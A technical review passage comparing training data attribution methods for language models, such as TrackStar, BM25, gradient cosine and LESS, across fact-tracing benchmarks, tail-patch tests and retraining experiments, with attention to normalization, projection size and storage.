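The ablation table has no row for $R$ without unit normalization. The version of TRAK with a factor for each token should be close to that setup, because its gradients are equivalent to loss gradients. It reached an MRR of 0.122, compared with 0.290 for the row with both $R$ and unit normalization. Unit normalization therefore seems to more than double the MRR, even after $R$ has shrunk the directions that many gradients share.

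### Searching all 365 million passages

No one has labeled which passages in C4 state which facts, so Chang and colleagues used an 11-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to judge whether one text implies another. They counted a passage as correct if the model gave it a score of at least 0.5. On a standard test of such judgments, the model had an F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, of 91.5. Its mistakes probably inflate recall@10 somewhat, because one false alarm among the ten passages is enough to count as a success.

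| Method | Tail-patch score | MRR | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | +0.83% | 0.687 | 0.845 |
| Gecko | +0.54% | 0.636 | 0.826 |
| Gradient dot product, with V | +0.04% | 0.003 | 0.015 |
| Gradient cosine, with V | +1.95% | 0.252 | 0.393 |
| TrackStar | +2.11% | 0.338 | 0.515 |

Unit normalization matters even more here than for the Wikipedia sentences. Without it, the method almost never finds a passage that states the fact, and its proponents barely change the answer's probability. C4 passages vary much more in length than single sentences, so differences in gradient size can distort the ranking more.

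All three gradient methods in this table divide by $\sqrt V$, so the C4 results can't show whether that correction helps, but they do show that it can't replace unit normalization. TrackStar adds both $R$ and the query gradients to the cosine method, so the table doesn't show their separate effects. Together they raise the MRR by 0.086 and the tail-patch score by 0.16 percentage points.

For 51.5% of the queries, TrackStar's top ten passages include one that implies the fact, a strong result for a search through 365 million passages. Its tail-patch score is more than twice its score on the Wikipedia sentences. BM25's score also doubles, from +0.41% to +0.83%, so part of the increase must come from the C4 passages themselves, which are longer and more numerous.

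### Passages that state a fact and passages that change the model

BM25 and Gecko are clearly better than TrackStar at finding text that states the fact, but the proponents TrackStar retrieves raise the answer's probability more. TrackStar's tail-patch score is 2.2 times BM25's for the Wikipedia sentences and 2.5 times BM25's for C4. Chang and colleagues use "attribution" for the ability to find supporting text and "influence" for the effect on the model, and conclude that the two are not the same.

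TrackStar trails BM25 in retrieval mostly because it more often fails to place a correct Wikipedia sentence in the top ten. It succeeds for 50% of facts, compared with 77% for BM25. Among the facts for which each method succeeds, the average reciprocal rank is 0.74 for TrackStar and 0.77 for BM25, if correct sentences below tenth place count as zero. In these cases, TrackStar usually ranks a correct sentence first or second.

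The task suits keyword search, because a text that states a fact usually contains both names. The labels for the Wikipedia sentences also favor it slightly. Many annotations in T-REx are incomplete, so Chang and colleagues added labels to some sentences because they contained both names. But this can't be the main reason for BM25's lead, since the lead is larger on C4, where a language model judges the passages.

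A shortage of correct sentences doesn't explain BM25's low tail-patch score either. Most of its top ten Wikipedia sentences must be something else, since each fact has only 2.5 labeled sentences on average, but BM25 still scores well below TrackStar when only the first result counts. The scores are then +0.81% for BM25, +0.94% for Gecko and +1.90% for TrackStar. The labeled sentences themselves score +0.89% on this measure.

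Sentences stating a fact raise its probability less than the sentences TrackStar finds, partly because of how the two sets are selected. The labeled sentences are a fixed set that people can identify without the model. TrackStar uses the model's gradients to choose, from 19.6 million sentences, those that should raise the answer's probability most. Unless sentences stating the fact had the largest effect in nearly every case, a good search of this kind would find others that raise it more. The result shows that such sentences exist, but it doesn't show that those stating the fact are unimportant.

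The averages also hide a difference between facts that the model knows and facts that it doesn't:

| Tail-patch score, Wikipedia sentences | Model answers correctly | Model answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled sentences | +0.32% | +1.10% |
| BM25 | +0.30% | +0.66% |
| Gecko | +0.21% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | +0.69% | +1.42% |

TrackStar's score is more than twice that of the labeled sentences for facts the model already knows and only 1.3 times as high for facts it gets wrong, though the difference in percentage points is about the same in both cases. The model learns much more from a sentence that states a fact it doesn't know, as one would expect if the low average partly reflects facts learned long before the final checkpoint.

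### What the influential passages contain

Chang and colleagues sorted TrackStar's C4 proponents by their relation to the query. For facts whose two entities appear together in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40% of the proponents imply the fact, and about another 40% match at least part of one entity's name. Across all facts, 62% of proponents contain at least part of the answer.

Many of the partial matches could support a guess. For the prompt "Lars Johansson speaks the following language:", the first proponent for "Swedish" is a family record about a man named Lars Johan Larsson, born in 1849. The record doesn't mention Johansson or his language, but a model could learn from text like this that people with such names speak Swedish.

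Similarly, the model correctly gives "Addis Ababa" as the city where Alemayehu Shumye died. The first proponent is a biography of Alemayehu G. Mariam, an American professor who writes about Ethiopian politics. The second is a short comment on a song with both "Addis Ababa" and "Alemayehu" in its title. The model may simply associate the first name with Ethiopia and name the country's capital.

Other proponents provide one step in the reasoning toward an answer. The first result for the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema says that he was born in Amsterdam to a family from the Netherlands. This makes "Dutch" a very good guess, though it doesn't strictly imply that he spoke Dutch.

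Some results seem to have little to do with the query. The first proponent for "Munich Symphony Orchestra originated in the following country: Germany" is a recording credit for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. For the founding of Cadillac in Detroit, it is an announcement for a podcast about comics and 1990s nostalgia. Chang and colleagues say that completely irrelevant results are relatively rare.

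The TrackStar paper suggests another cause of errors besides the weak matches that add up in repetitive passages. The share of proponents that imply the fact or match its names is lower for facts with 10,000 or more matching passages than for moderately common ones. The model probably learned such facts, for instance that Munich is in Germany, early in training. The passages that taught them may now have small or uninformative gradients, so weaker matches rank highest. Some of these very common "facts" are also errors in the data, such as a query that asks for the country of a place called "City".

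TrackStar can also trace wrong answers. For 28.5% of the answers marked as wrong, at least one of the top ten passages implied the model's answer, and in many of these cases the answer was defensible. The model called Ricky Gervais an actor, while T-REx lists only "comedian". It placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom instead of Australia, and the first proponent describes a Victoria Park in London. But only 7.1% of proponents for wrong answers implied the model's answer, and partial matches were far more common. This fits the idea that the model often guesses from incomplete information.

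In a smaller study, *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) found a similar mixture with a different method. They trained a GPT-2-style model on English Wikipedia and ranked sentences with K-FAC, an influence-function method closely related to EK-FAC. Of the ten most influential sentences for each fact, 66% contained only one of the fact's two entities and 19% contained both. About 22% were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute the fragments' high ranking to unit normalization, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

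Sindlinger and colleagues analyzed only facts that the model learned from the full data but failed to learn when they removed the sentences mentioning both entities. For less common entities, they also removed sentences mentioning only one. The removed sentences clearly mattered for these facts, yet those mentioning both entities made up less than a fifth of the top results. Sentences mentioning only one entity may also have helped teach the facts, or the method may rank them too highly. The proportions alone don't show which explanation is right, either here or for TrackStar's partial matches.

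### Larger models and longer training

TrackStar finds more sentences that state the fact when it uses a larger model or a later checkpoint. Chang and colleagues conclude that better models rely more on text that implies a fact and less on loose associations. This is plausible, since a model that has learned a person's native language doesn't have to infer it from the name.

Another possible explanation for the trend is that better models represent the meaning of text more accurately, which would make their gradients work better for retrieval whether or not the models learned the queried facts from the retrieved sentences. TrackStar's results offer some support for this. Its MRR is 0.358 for facts that the 8-billion-parameter model answers correctly and 0.379 for those it gets wrong, so successful retrieval doesn't require the model to know the fact.

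The gap remains wide at the largest model size tested. With the 8-billion-parameter model, TrackStar's MRR is still well below BM25's, and its proponents still have a higher tail-patch score than the labeled sentences. Three model sizes and one corpus are not enough to tell whether the gap would eventually close.

### What a tail-patch step measures

Chang and colleagues use the tail-patch score because retraining an 8-billion-parameter model without particular passages would take too much compute. Unlike a label, the score measures a real change in the model's behavior, but it is closely related mathematically to the methods it is used to evaluate.

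To first order, and ignoring Adafactor's additional scaling, one training step on a passage changes the log-probability of the answer in proportion to the one-sided score, which divides only the passage's gradient by $\sqrt V$. TrackStar calculates a modified version of this score from the same gradients at the same final checkpoint, while BM25 and Gecko use no information about the model. The lower tail-patch scores of BM25 and Gecko therefore show that TrackStar predicts the effect of one more training step better than text similarity does, but they don't show which passages taught the model the fact.

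The comparison among gradient methods is more informative because the first-order calculation doesn't guarantee that the corrections will help. Unit normalization and $R$ both move TrackStar away from the one-sided score, yet they improve the measured effect of the retrieved passages.

The tail-patch test also uses far fewer passages per step than pretraining did. Pretraining made two passes over 365 million passages in 187,000 steps, or about 3,900 passages per step, so each passage contributed only a small part of an update. Because one passage determines the whole update in the tail-patch test, its effect may be much larger than it was during pretraining.

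The test also doesn't show when the model learned the fact. Suppose the model learned an obscure fact from a single passage halfway through training and now predicts every word of that passage confidently. Another training step on the passage would change little, although the model would never have learned the fact without it. If 1,000 passages state a common fact, another step on one of them may still raise the answer's probability, but removing that passage would make almost no difference.

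Averaging changes in probability adds a further distortion. For an answer of one token with probability $p$, a small change $\Delta f$ in the log-odds changes the probability by

$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\Delta f$$

The same change in log-odds thus adds about 25 times as much probability at $p=0.5$ as at $p=0.99$, so the average depends mostly on facts the model is uncertain about and little on those it knows best.

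### Comparing the tail-patch score with retraining

Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, checked the tail-patch score against retraining in a small model. They trained GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) on 232,585 sequences of Wikipedia text. To compute the linear datamodeling score, they trained five models on each of 100 random halves of the data. The tail-patch score rose almost linearly with the datamodeling score across several methods and settings.

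The main exception was a method that compares the model's internal representations of two texts instead of their gradients. Li and colleagues suspect that a test based on a gradient step puts such methods at a disadvantage. If they are right, the tail-patch score is reasonable for comparing the gradient methods in Chang and colleagues' tables with each other, but less reliable for comparing them with BM25 or Gecko. The datamodeling score also has a different purpose, since it adds up the scores of half the training data instead of testing the removal of the top ten passages.

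Results from different papers are hard to compare because the papers use different versions of the test. Chang and colleagues take a separate step on each example. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) takes one step on the top 128 examples together and measures the change in log-probability, and Li and colleagues also combine the top examples into one step. Combining examples tends to cancel the parts of their gradients that they don't share, which separate steps keep.

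Another variant seems to contradict the C4 results. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, trained a GPT-2-style model on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and traced 25 sentences it had generated. They took one training step on each method's top results and measured the absolute change in the sentence's probability, divided by the original probability. With ten results, the score was 8.9% for TrackStar, 8.8% for random training sequences and 57.0% for BM25.

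The queries and the measure differ from those of Chang and colleagues. A whole generated sentence may repeat the wording of a training text, which makes that text easy for BM25 to find. The relative change in probability also grows quickly with the length of the sentence. If a step raises the log-probability of each of 20 tokens by 0.05, the probability of the whole sentence increases by 172%. And because the score uses the absolute value of the change, a step that makes the sentence less likely also raises a method's score. Still, the result suggests that TrackStar's advantage on short factual answers may not extend to longer text.

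Berdoz and colleagues also retrained a model on a small collection of books, each time leaving out the top 20, 50 or 100 sequences found by one method. The loss rose most when they removed the sequences chosen by their own method, which also scored best on their tail-patch measure at the same or similar numbers of results. They see this as support for the measure, but they tested only four queries, too few to show how well the measure predicts the effect of removal in general.

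### Projection size and storage

The arithmetic behind the 87-terabyte index is simple. TrackStar stores 65,536 numbers for each of 365 million passages, and a standard number takes up four bytes:

$$365{,}000{,}000 \times 65{,}536 \times 4 \approx 9.57\times10^{13}\ \text{bytes}$$

This is 95.7 terabytes if a terabyte is a trillion bytes, or 87.0 in binary units, where a terabyte is $2^{40}$ bytes. The reported size therefore matches full four-byte storage with almost no overhead.

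Building the index requires a forward and backward pass through the model for every passage, which takes about as much computation as one of the two training epochs. The researchers do this only once, but every new batch of queries requires reading the whole index, which would take more than five hours at five gigabytes per second. In a much smaller setting, Li and colleagues found that a comparable method spent 96% of its query time loading stored gradients.

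Chang and colleagues tested whether they could use shorter vectors. Both the MRR and the tail-patch score improved as the vectors grew. The improvement was leveling off at around 65,536 numbers per vector for the two smaller models, but not for the largest. They stopped there because of memory limits, so TrackStar's results for the 8-billion-parameter model probably understate what the method could do with more storage. Chang and colleagues suspect that facts about many different people and places are especially hard to compress, and that other tasks may need fewer numbers.

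The leveling off in small models may apply only to finding facts. In Li and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2 small, TrackStar's datamodeling score rose from 0.134 to 0.180 and then 0.262 as the vectors grew from about 83,000 numbers to 332,000 and 1.3 million. Storage increased from 36 to 575 gibibytes (units of $2^{30}$ bytes). The datamodeling score depends on small effects across the whole training set, which may require more detail than finding a few strong matches.

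LoRIF reduces storage by replacing each projected gradient matrix with the product of a column and a row. For one of TrackStar's 64-by-64 blocks, this means storing 128 numbers instead of 4,096, which would shrink the C4 index from 87 terabytes to less than 3. The approximation is rough, keeping only about 30% to 39% of the gradients' squared norm in GPT-2 small and OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

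Li and colleagues still found that, for a given amount of storage, larger projections with this rough compression worked better than smaller projections stored more exactly. On OLMo-3-7B, they increased the projection from about 400,000 numbers per example to about 26 million before compressing it. Storage grew only eightfold, from 81 to 647 gibibytes, and the tail-patch score doubled, from 0.495% to 0.986%.

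## What other benchmarks and retraining tests show

TrackStar's ablations all use one training corpus, one kind of query and one family of models, so other tests are needed to show whether the same corrections help elsewhere. The oldest such test is the fact-tracing benchmark that Akyürek and colleagues published in 2022. They fine-tuned a language model on Wikipedia sentences with a name masked out, then checked whether each method ranked the sentences labeled as stating a fact above a few hundred others. Their gradient method already divided gradients by second-moment estimates and used cosine similarity, but it found the labeled sentences less reliably than BM25 did.

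### DATE-LM

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, blame this result on the benchmark, because the labeled sentences share so many words with the queries. They built a test in which a model learns false facts. They chose 20 answers, such as "Italy", and replaced each with a wrong one in half of the training examples that contained it. In one altered example, caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, comes from Canada. The training set has 5,473 examples, including 3,000 unrelated facts.

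The queries are new prompts to which the fine-tuned model consistently gives the planted answer. One such answer is that Pietro Ferrero died in Canada. The correct documents are the altered examples with the same swap. The table gives each method's recall@50 and MRR on three models.

| Model and measure | BM25 | Hidden-state cosine | Grad-Dot | Grad-Sim | LESS | DataInf | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
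| Pythia-1B, recall@50 | 0.305 | 0.376 | 0.466 | 0.493 | 0.500 | 0.472 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1B, MRR | 0.771 | 0.790 | 0.768 | 0.836 | 0.772 | 0.765 | 0.766 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, recall@50 | 0.236 | 0.552 | 0.465 | 0.584 | 0.573 | 0.475 | 0.485 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MRR | 0.683 | 0.758 | 0.786 | 0.839 | 0.807 | 0.785 | 0.881 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recall@50 | 0.313 | 0.625 | 0.226 | 0.626 | 0.491 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MRR | 0.826 | 0.965 | 0.303 | 0.970 | 0.991 | – | – |

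Grad-Sim uses cosine similarity where Grad-Dot uses dot products, so the two columns differ only in unit normalization. Normalization improves both metrics on all three models, and it raises the MRR on the largest model from 0.303 to 0.970.

DataInf and EK-FAC add a curvature correction to the dot product without normalizing. Their recall is never more than 0.02 above Grad-Dot's, and the only sizable gain is in EK-FAC's MRR on Llama-3.2-1B. Curvature correction alone therefore improves little on Grad-Dot in these tests, but both methods needed too much computation to run on the 8-billion-parameter model, where Grad-Dot had the most room to improve.

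The LESS column is harder to interpret. In this version, LESS uses a single checkpoint and differs from Grad-Sim in two ways: it adjusts the gradients for Adam and projects them to 8,192 numbers. Its results are sometimes better than Grad-Sim's and sometimes worse. A loss from the projection could be hiding a gain from the Adam adjustment.

Grad-Sim consistently beats the baselines, but its lead over the cosine similarity of the model's hidden states nearly disappears on the largest model. Jiao and colleagues conclude that attribution methods consistently beat the baselines, although the other gradient methods sometimes fall behind the hidden-state baseline.

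### What changes when the wording no longer matches

Jiao and colleagues also ran the same three models on 285 facts from the older benchmark, with 6,708 training examples. BM25 did best, with an MRR between 0.68 and 0.85, compared with 0.27 to 0.47 for Grad-Sim and 0.01 to 0.11 for Grad-Dot. Normalization therefore helped again. The two candidate sets are about the same size, so size doesn't explain why the order of the methods changed.

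Lexical overlap is part of the explanation, but the tests also differ in the number of correct documents. The older benchmark has ten per fact, while the new one has about 60 per swap, because 2,473 examples are divided among 20 answers and half of the examples are altered. Having 60 correct documents makes it much easier to rank one of them first, which raises every method's MRR. It also limits recall, because the top 50 results can hold at most about 80% of them.

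The new test also has a different goal, which is to find the training examples from which the model learned to give one answer in place of another. The caciocavallo example is therefore a correct source for the query about Ferrero, although it mentions neither him nor his death. These examples are reasonable to trace, but finding them is weak evidence that a method can find the one document about a particular person.

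Jiao and colleagues then removed the ten highest-ranked examples for each answer and retrained the model. The table shows the share of queries for which the retrained model still gave the planted answer.

| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 17.9% | 22.2% | 27.3% |
| Grad-Dot | 17.0% | 24.1% | 32.5% |
| Grad-Sim | 12.7% | 10.2% | 1.0% |
| LESS | 12.4% | 14.8% | 23.0% |

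This is retraining evidence for unit normalization by itself, which TrackStar's experiments lack. The absolute drops are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers chose queries that the original model answered with the planted error every time. The error rate therefore starts at 100%, and any retraining could lower it. They report no comparison with removing random training examples.

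On the older benchmark, removing the ten examples that LESS ranked highest left the 8-billion-parameter model with 29.3% of the facts, while removing BM25's choices left it with 39.3%. Yet LESS found almost none of the labeled sentences for that model (recall@50 of 0.036). Chang and colleagues found the same difference between documents that state a fact and documents that change the model's answer.

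Another part of DATE-LM tests whether the methods can find fewer than 100 harmful examples hidden among 10,000 ordinary conversations. The measure is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. Normalization raised this area from 0.52 to 0.58, from 0.55 to 0.69 and from 0.37 to 0.57 on the three models. When the researchers added polite refusals of harmful requests to the training data, Grad-Sim fell to between 0.44 and 0.51, because it did not reliably distinguish the refusals from harmful answers to similar requests. A purpose-built safety classifier fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. Normalized gradients still respond strongly to similarities between texts other than the property of interest.

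### Retraining on random subsets

Removing a few top-ranked documents tests only the top of a ranking, whereas the linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the scores together. Let $y_k$ be how well a model trained on the random subset $A_k$ does on the query, and let $s_i$ be the score that a method gives document $i$. The method's prediction and its datamodeling score are then

$$\hat y_k=\sum_{i\in A_k}s_i,\qquad \text{LDS}=\rho(y,\hat y)$$

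Here $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation across the $K$ models. If a method ranks four models 1, 2, 3, 4 and the actual order has the first two swapped, the score is 0.8. A method with no information scores about 0.

In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) applied this test to pretraining, using 256 subsets that each kept about 30% of the data. Their method, also called STRIDE, learns small adjustments to a model's internal activations instead of comparing gradients. The adjustments imitate the effect of training on each subset, and the method then identifies which documents best explain those effects. The table gives average scores over 500 queries for four model sizes.

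| Method | 286M | 537M | 897M | 1.38B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF (keywords) | 0.084 | 0.095 | 0.086 | 0.089 |
| GTE (text embeddings) | 0.101 | 0.113 | 0.103 | 0.128 |
| LoGra | 0.113 | 0.127 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| STRIDE | 0.158 | 0.179 | 0.160 | 0.167 |

LoGra is the only gradient method in this comparison, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of any correction. LoGra uses a two-sided projection and a curvature matrix, and Dagli and colleagues list neither division by $\sqrt V$ nor unit normalization among its settings. It does slightly better than a small text-embedding model at three sizes and worse at the largest.

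Gradients can probably do better than this. The projection keeps only 8 × 8 = 64 numbers per weight matrix and leaves out the attention layers. In Li and colleagues' experiments, larger projections raised TrackStar's datamodeling score considerably.

There is also reason for some caution about the results for the largest model. The paper says LoGra was too slow to finish at that size, but the table includes a LoGra score for that model. Training 256 models of 1.38 billion parameters on 30% of 18.2 billion tokens would take roughly a year on the single H100 GPU the paper describes, so those runs were probably shorter or used other machines.

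Even with 256 subsets, the score for one query is very noisy. Chance alone gives a rank correlation over 256 points a standard deviation of about 0.06, which is as large as the spread between queries that Dagli and colleagues report for LoGra. Averages over the 500 queries are more precise, but all the queries share the same retrained models, so their errors aren't independent.

A second experiment includes more gradient methods, but on a fine-tuned model with 500 million parameters. The table leaves out a fourth dataset, for which the researchers used only five subsets.

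| Method | Corrections | Alpaca | Tulu | FLAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | none | 0.092 | 0.108 | 0.148 |
| LoGra | curvature | 0.069 | 0.102 | 0.133 |
| LESS | Adam update, cosine | 0.096 | 0.130 | 0.164 |
| DsDm | as in TRAK | 0.122 | 0.143 | 0.197 |

LESS does better than TracIn on all three datasets, but only by 0.004 to 0.023, even though its two corrections make a large difference in other tests. One possible reason is that cosines don't add up over documents, and this score depends on adding them. The comparison also isn't controlled, because TracIn here uses only the gradients of the last feed-forward layer, whereas LESS uses projected gradients of the LoRA matrices. LoGra and DsDm also differ in which parameters they use, so these are comparisons of whole methods.

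A method can do well on the datamodeling score but poorly on the tail-patch score. Dagli and colleagues took one training step on STRIDE's top documents and compared the result with a step on random ones. The change in log-probability per token differed by at most 0.0125, and in 10 of 12 cases the difference was negative. They count negative values as success, but by their own formula a negative value means that the random documents helped more. Whichever sign is right, a single step on STRIDE's top documents had very little effect, even though STRIDE had the best datamodeling score in pretraining. Li and colleagues had seen a similar mismatch for another method based on internal representations.

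### Separating LESS's gradients from its selection rule

LESS uses gradient features to measure similarity and a rule to select training examples based on it. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) varied the features and the rule separately. They compared LESS's features with averaged hidden states and with embeddings from a separate sentence encoder, using cosine similarity for all three. The study compares gradients with other representations, but it doesn't compare Adam updates with raw gradients, or cosines with dot products.

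One experiment sorted a pool of instruction data by similarity to the target examples, split it into ten groups, and trained Llama-2-7B on 500 examples from each. With LESS's features, the loss on the target examples rose steadily from the nearest group to the farthest. The other two representations showed no consistent pattern. But the sentence encoder's nearest group gave higher accuracy than LESS's nearest group on four of five tasks, despite a much higher loss.

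The result was the same with larger selections of up to 10,000 examples, where LESS's features always gave the lowest loss but gave the highest accuracy on only three of the five tasks. With a newer pool of instruction data, the text-based representations matched or beat LESS on accuracy. The gradients predict loss, as the first-order derivation implies they should, but Xia and colleagues had already found that lower loss doesn't always bring higher accuracy.

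LESS's selection rule turned out to be a weakness. It scores each candidate by its highest similarity to any target example, then takes the highest-scoring candidates. If one target example has cosines of around 0.5 with thousands of candidates and another has none above 0.2, the rule will fill the whole selection with matches for the first. Nayak and colleagues found that cycling through the target examples and selecting the nearest remaining candidate to each worked better at small budgets.

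This may help explain a poor result for LESS in DATE-LM. Jiao and colleagues used it to choose 10,000 of 200,000 instruction examples for Llama-3.1-8B, simply taking the highest scores, and it did no better than random choice:

| Selection by | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 |
| Grad-Sim | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 |

For this task they left out the projection, so the last two rows isolate the Adam correction. The correction raises scores by 1.6 and 1.7 points on the first two benchmarks and lowers the score on the third by 1.3. Three random selections differed by up to 1.5 points on MMLU, so the correction may have no effect here. Xia and colleagues' own comparison of optimizers was just as inconclusive.

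LESS, LoGra and keyword matching performed about equally well in STRIDE's data-selection test. Fine-tuning on 1,000 selected examples gave an average score of 49.5 with LESS, 49.9 with LoGra and 49.5 with keyword matching, compared with 43.0 for random examples.

### How far the methods agree

Methods that do equally well on a benchmark might be finding the same documents or different ones that are equally useful. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* compares 12 methods with each other but does not test which is right. It covers seven models, each fine-tuned on five datasets, and scores 1,000 random documents in each case. Four of the methods use gradients: raw, unit-length, Adam-adjusted and Hessian-adjusted.

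Documents that are close together under one kind of gradient tend to be close under the others. But the rankings from Hessian-adjusted gradients were, on average, almost uncorrelated with those from the other three kinds.

Another test seems to contradict this. For each query, the researchers took random pairs of documents and trained a small regression to predict, from one method's scores, which document in each pair another method would rank higher. When the two methods were Adam-adjusted and Hessian-adjusted gradients, the regression was right 56% of the time on general instruction data and about 67% to 76% on the other datasets. The researchers' explanation is that methods can agree on the relative importance of documents without agreeing on the full ranking.

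The algebra points to a different explanation. The regression has one weight and no constant term, so for each query it can only keep the first method's order or reverse it. Let $\tau$ be Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs that two methods order the same way minus the share they order oppositely. Apart from sampling error, the accuracy is then

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1+|\tau|}{2}$$

An accuracy of 75% means that $|\tau|$ averages about 0.5. If the ordinary correlation also averages close to zero, the two methods must agree in some cases and roughly reverse each other's order in others. A reversed ranking is a serious disagreement for anyone looking for proponents, because one method's strongest proponents are at the bottom of the other's list.

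Gradients and text-based methods agreed poorly even by this generous measure, with accuracies of at most 65%. A common shortcut uses a low-compute search such as BM25 to pick a few thousand documents, then ranks them with gradients. Because agreement is low, the search could leave out many of the documents that gradients would have ranked highest.

### Why the results conflict

The number of candidates explains some of the differences. Grad-Dot does fairly well on DATE-LM's 5,473 examples, at least with the smaller models, but the same dot product did badly on the millions of Wikipedia sentences in TrackStar's ablations. The larger set contains many more unrelated documents with very large gradients. Small benchmarks therefore tend to understate the value of normalization and can make a weak method look usable.

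Fine-tuning also differs from pretraining in ways that affect particular corrections. DATE-LM, CATT and the agreement study all use fine-tuned models. Their training runs are short, and gradients at the end of training may still resemble those at the time of learning. The clearest gains from matching the optimizer also come from short runs, in the leave-one-out tests of AdamW-influence. Of the newer studies here, only STRIDE retrains models to test attribution for pretraining data, and its one gradient baseline has no optimizer correction and apparently no normalization.

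The largest conflict, between BM25 and gradient methods, arises mostly because the tests define a correct result differently. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, distinguish data that contributed to a model's behavior from sources that corroborate its output, much as Chang and colleagues distinguished influence from attribution. Labeled sentences are corroborating sources, which keyword search methods like BM25 are well suited to finding. Removal tests measure contribution, and the normalized gradient methods in DATE-LM usually did better than BM25 on them.

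Tests of contribution also differ in what they measure. Matlin and colleagues point out that removing a document, changing its weight and replacing part of the data mixture are different interventions, so a good estimate for one may be poor for another. A tail-patch step adds a document at the end of training. DATE-LM's retraining test removes ten examples per answer. STRIDE's subsets leave out 70% of the data, so its results also depend on the many small effects of examples far down the ranking.

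Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment by Coalson and colleagues whose results also depended on the unit of removal. Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to trace toxic output in a 160-million-parameter model. Retraining without the top-ranked 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Retraining without half of the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model's perplexity 21% worse.

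The researchers then scored individual tokens, subtracted the gradients of non-toxic queries, and penalized about 2% of the tokens during pretraining. This cut toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level in models of up to 1 billion parameters. The result supports both token-level scoring and removing shared directions. It doesn't show how much each contributed, because the experiment introduced both at once and also used a penalty instead of deletion.
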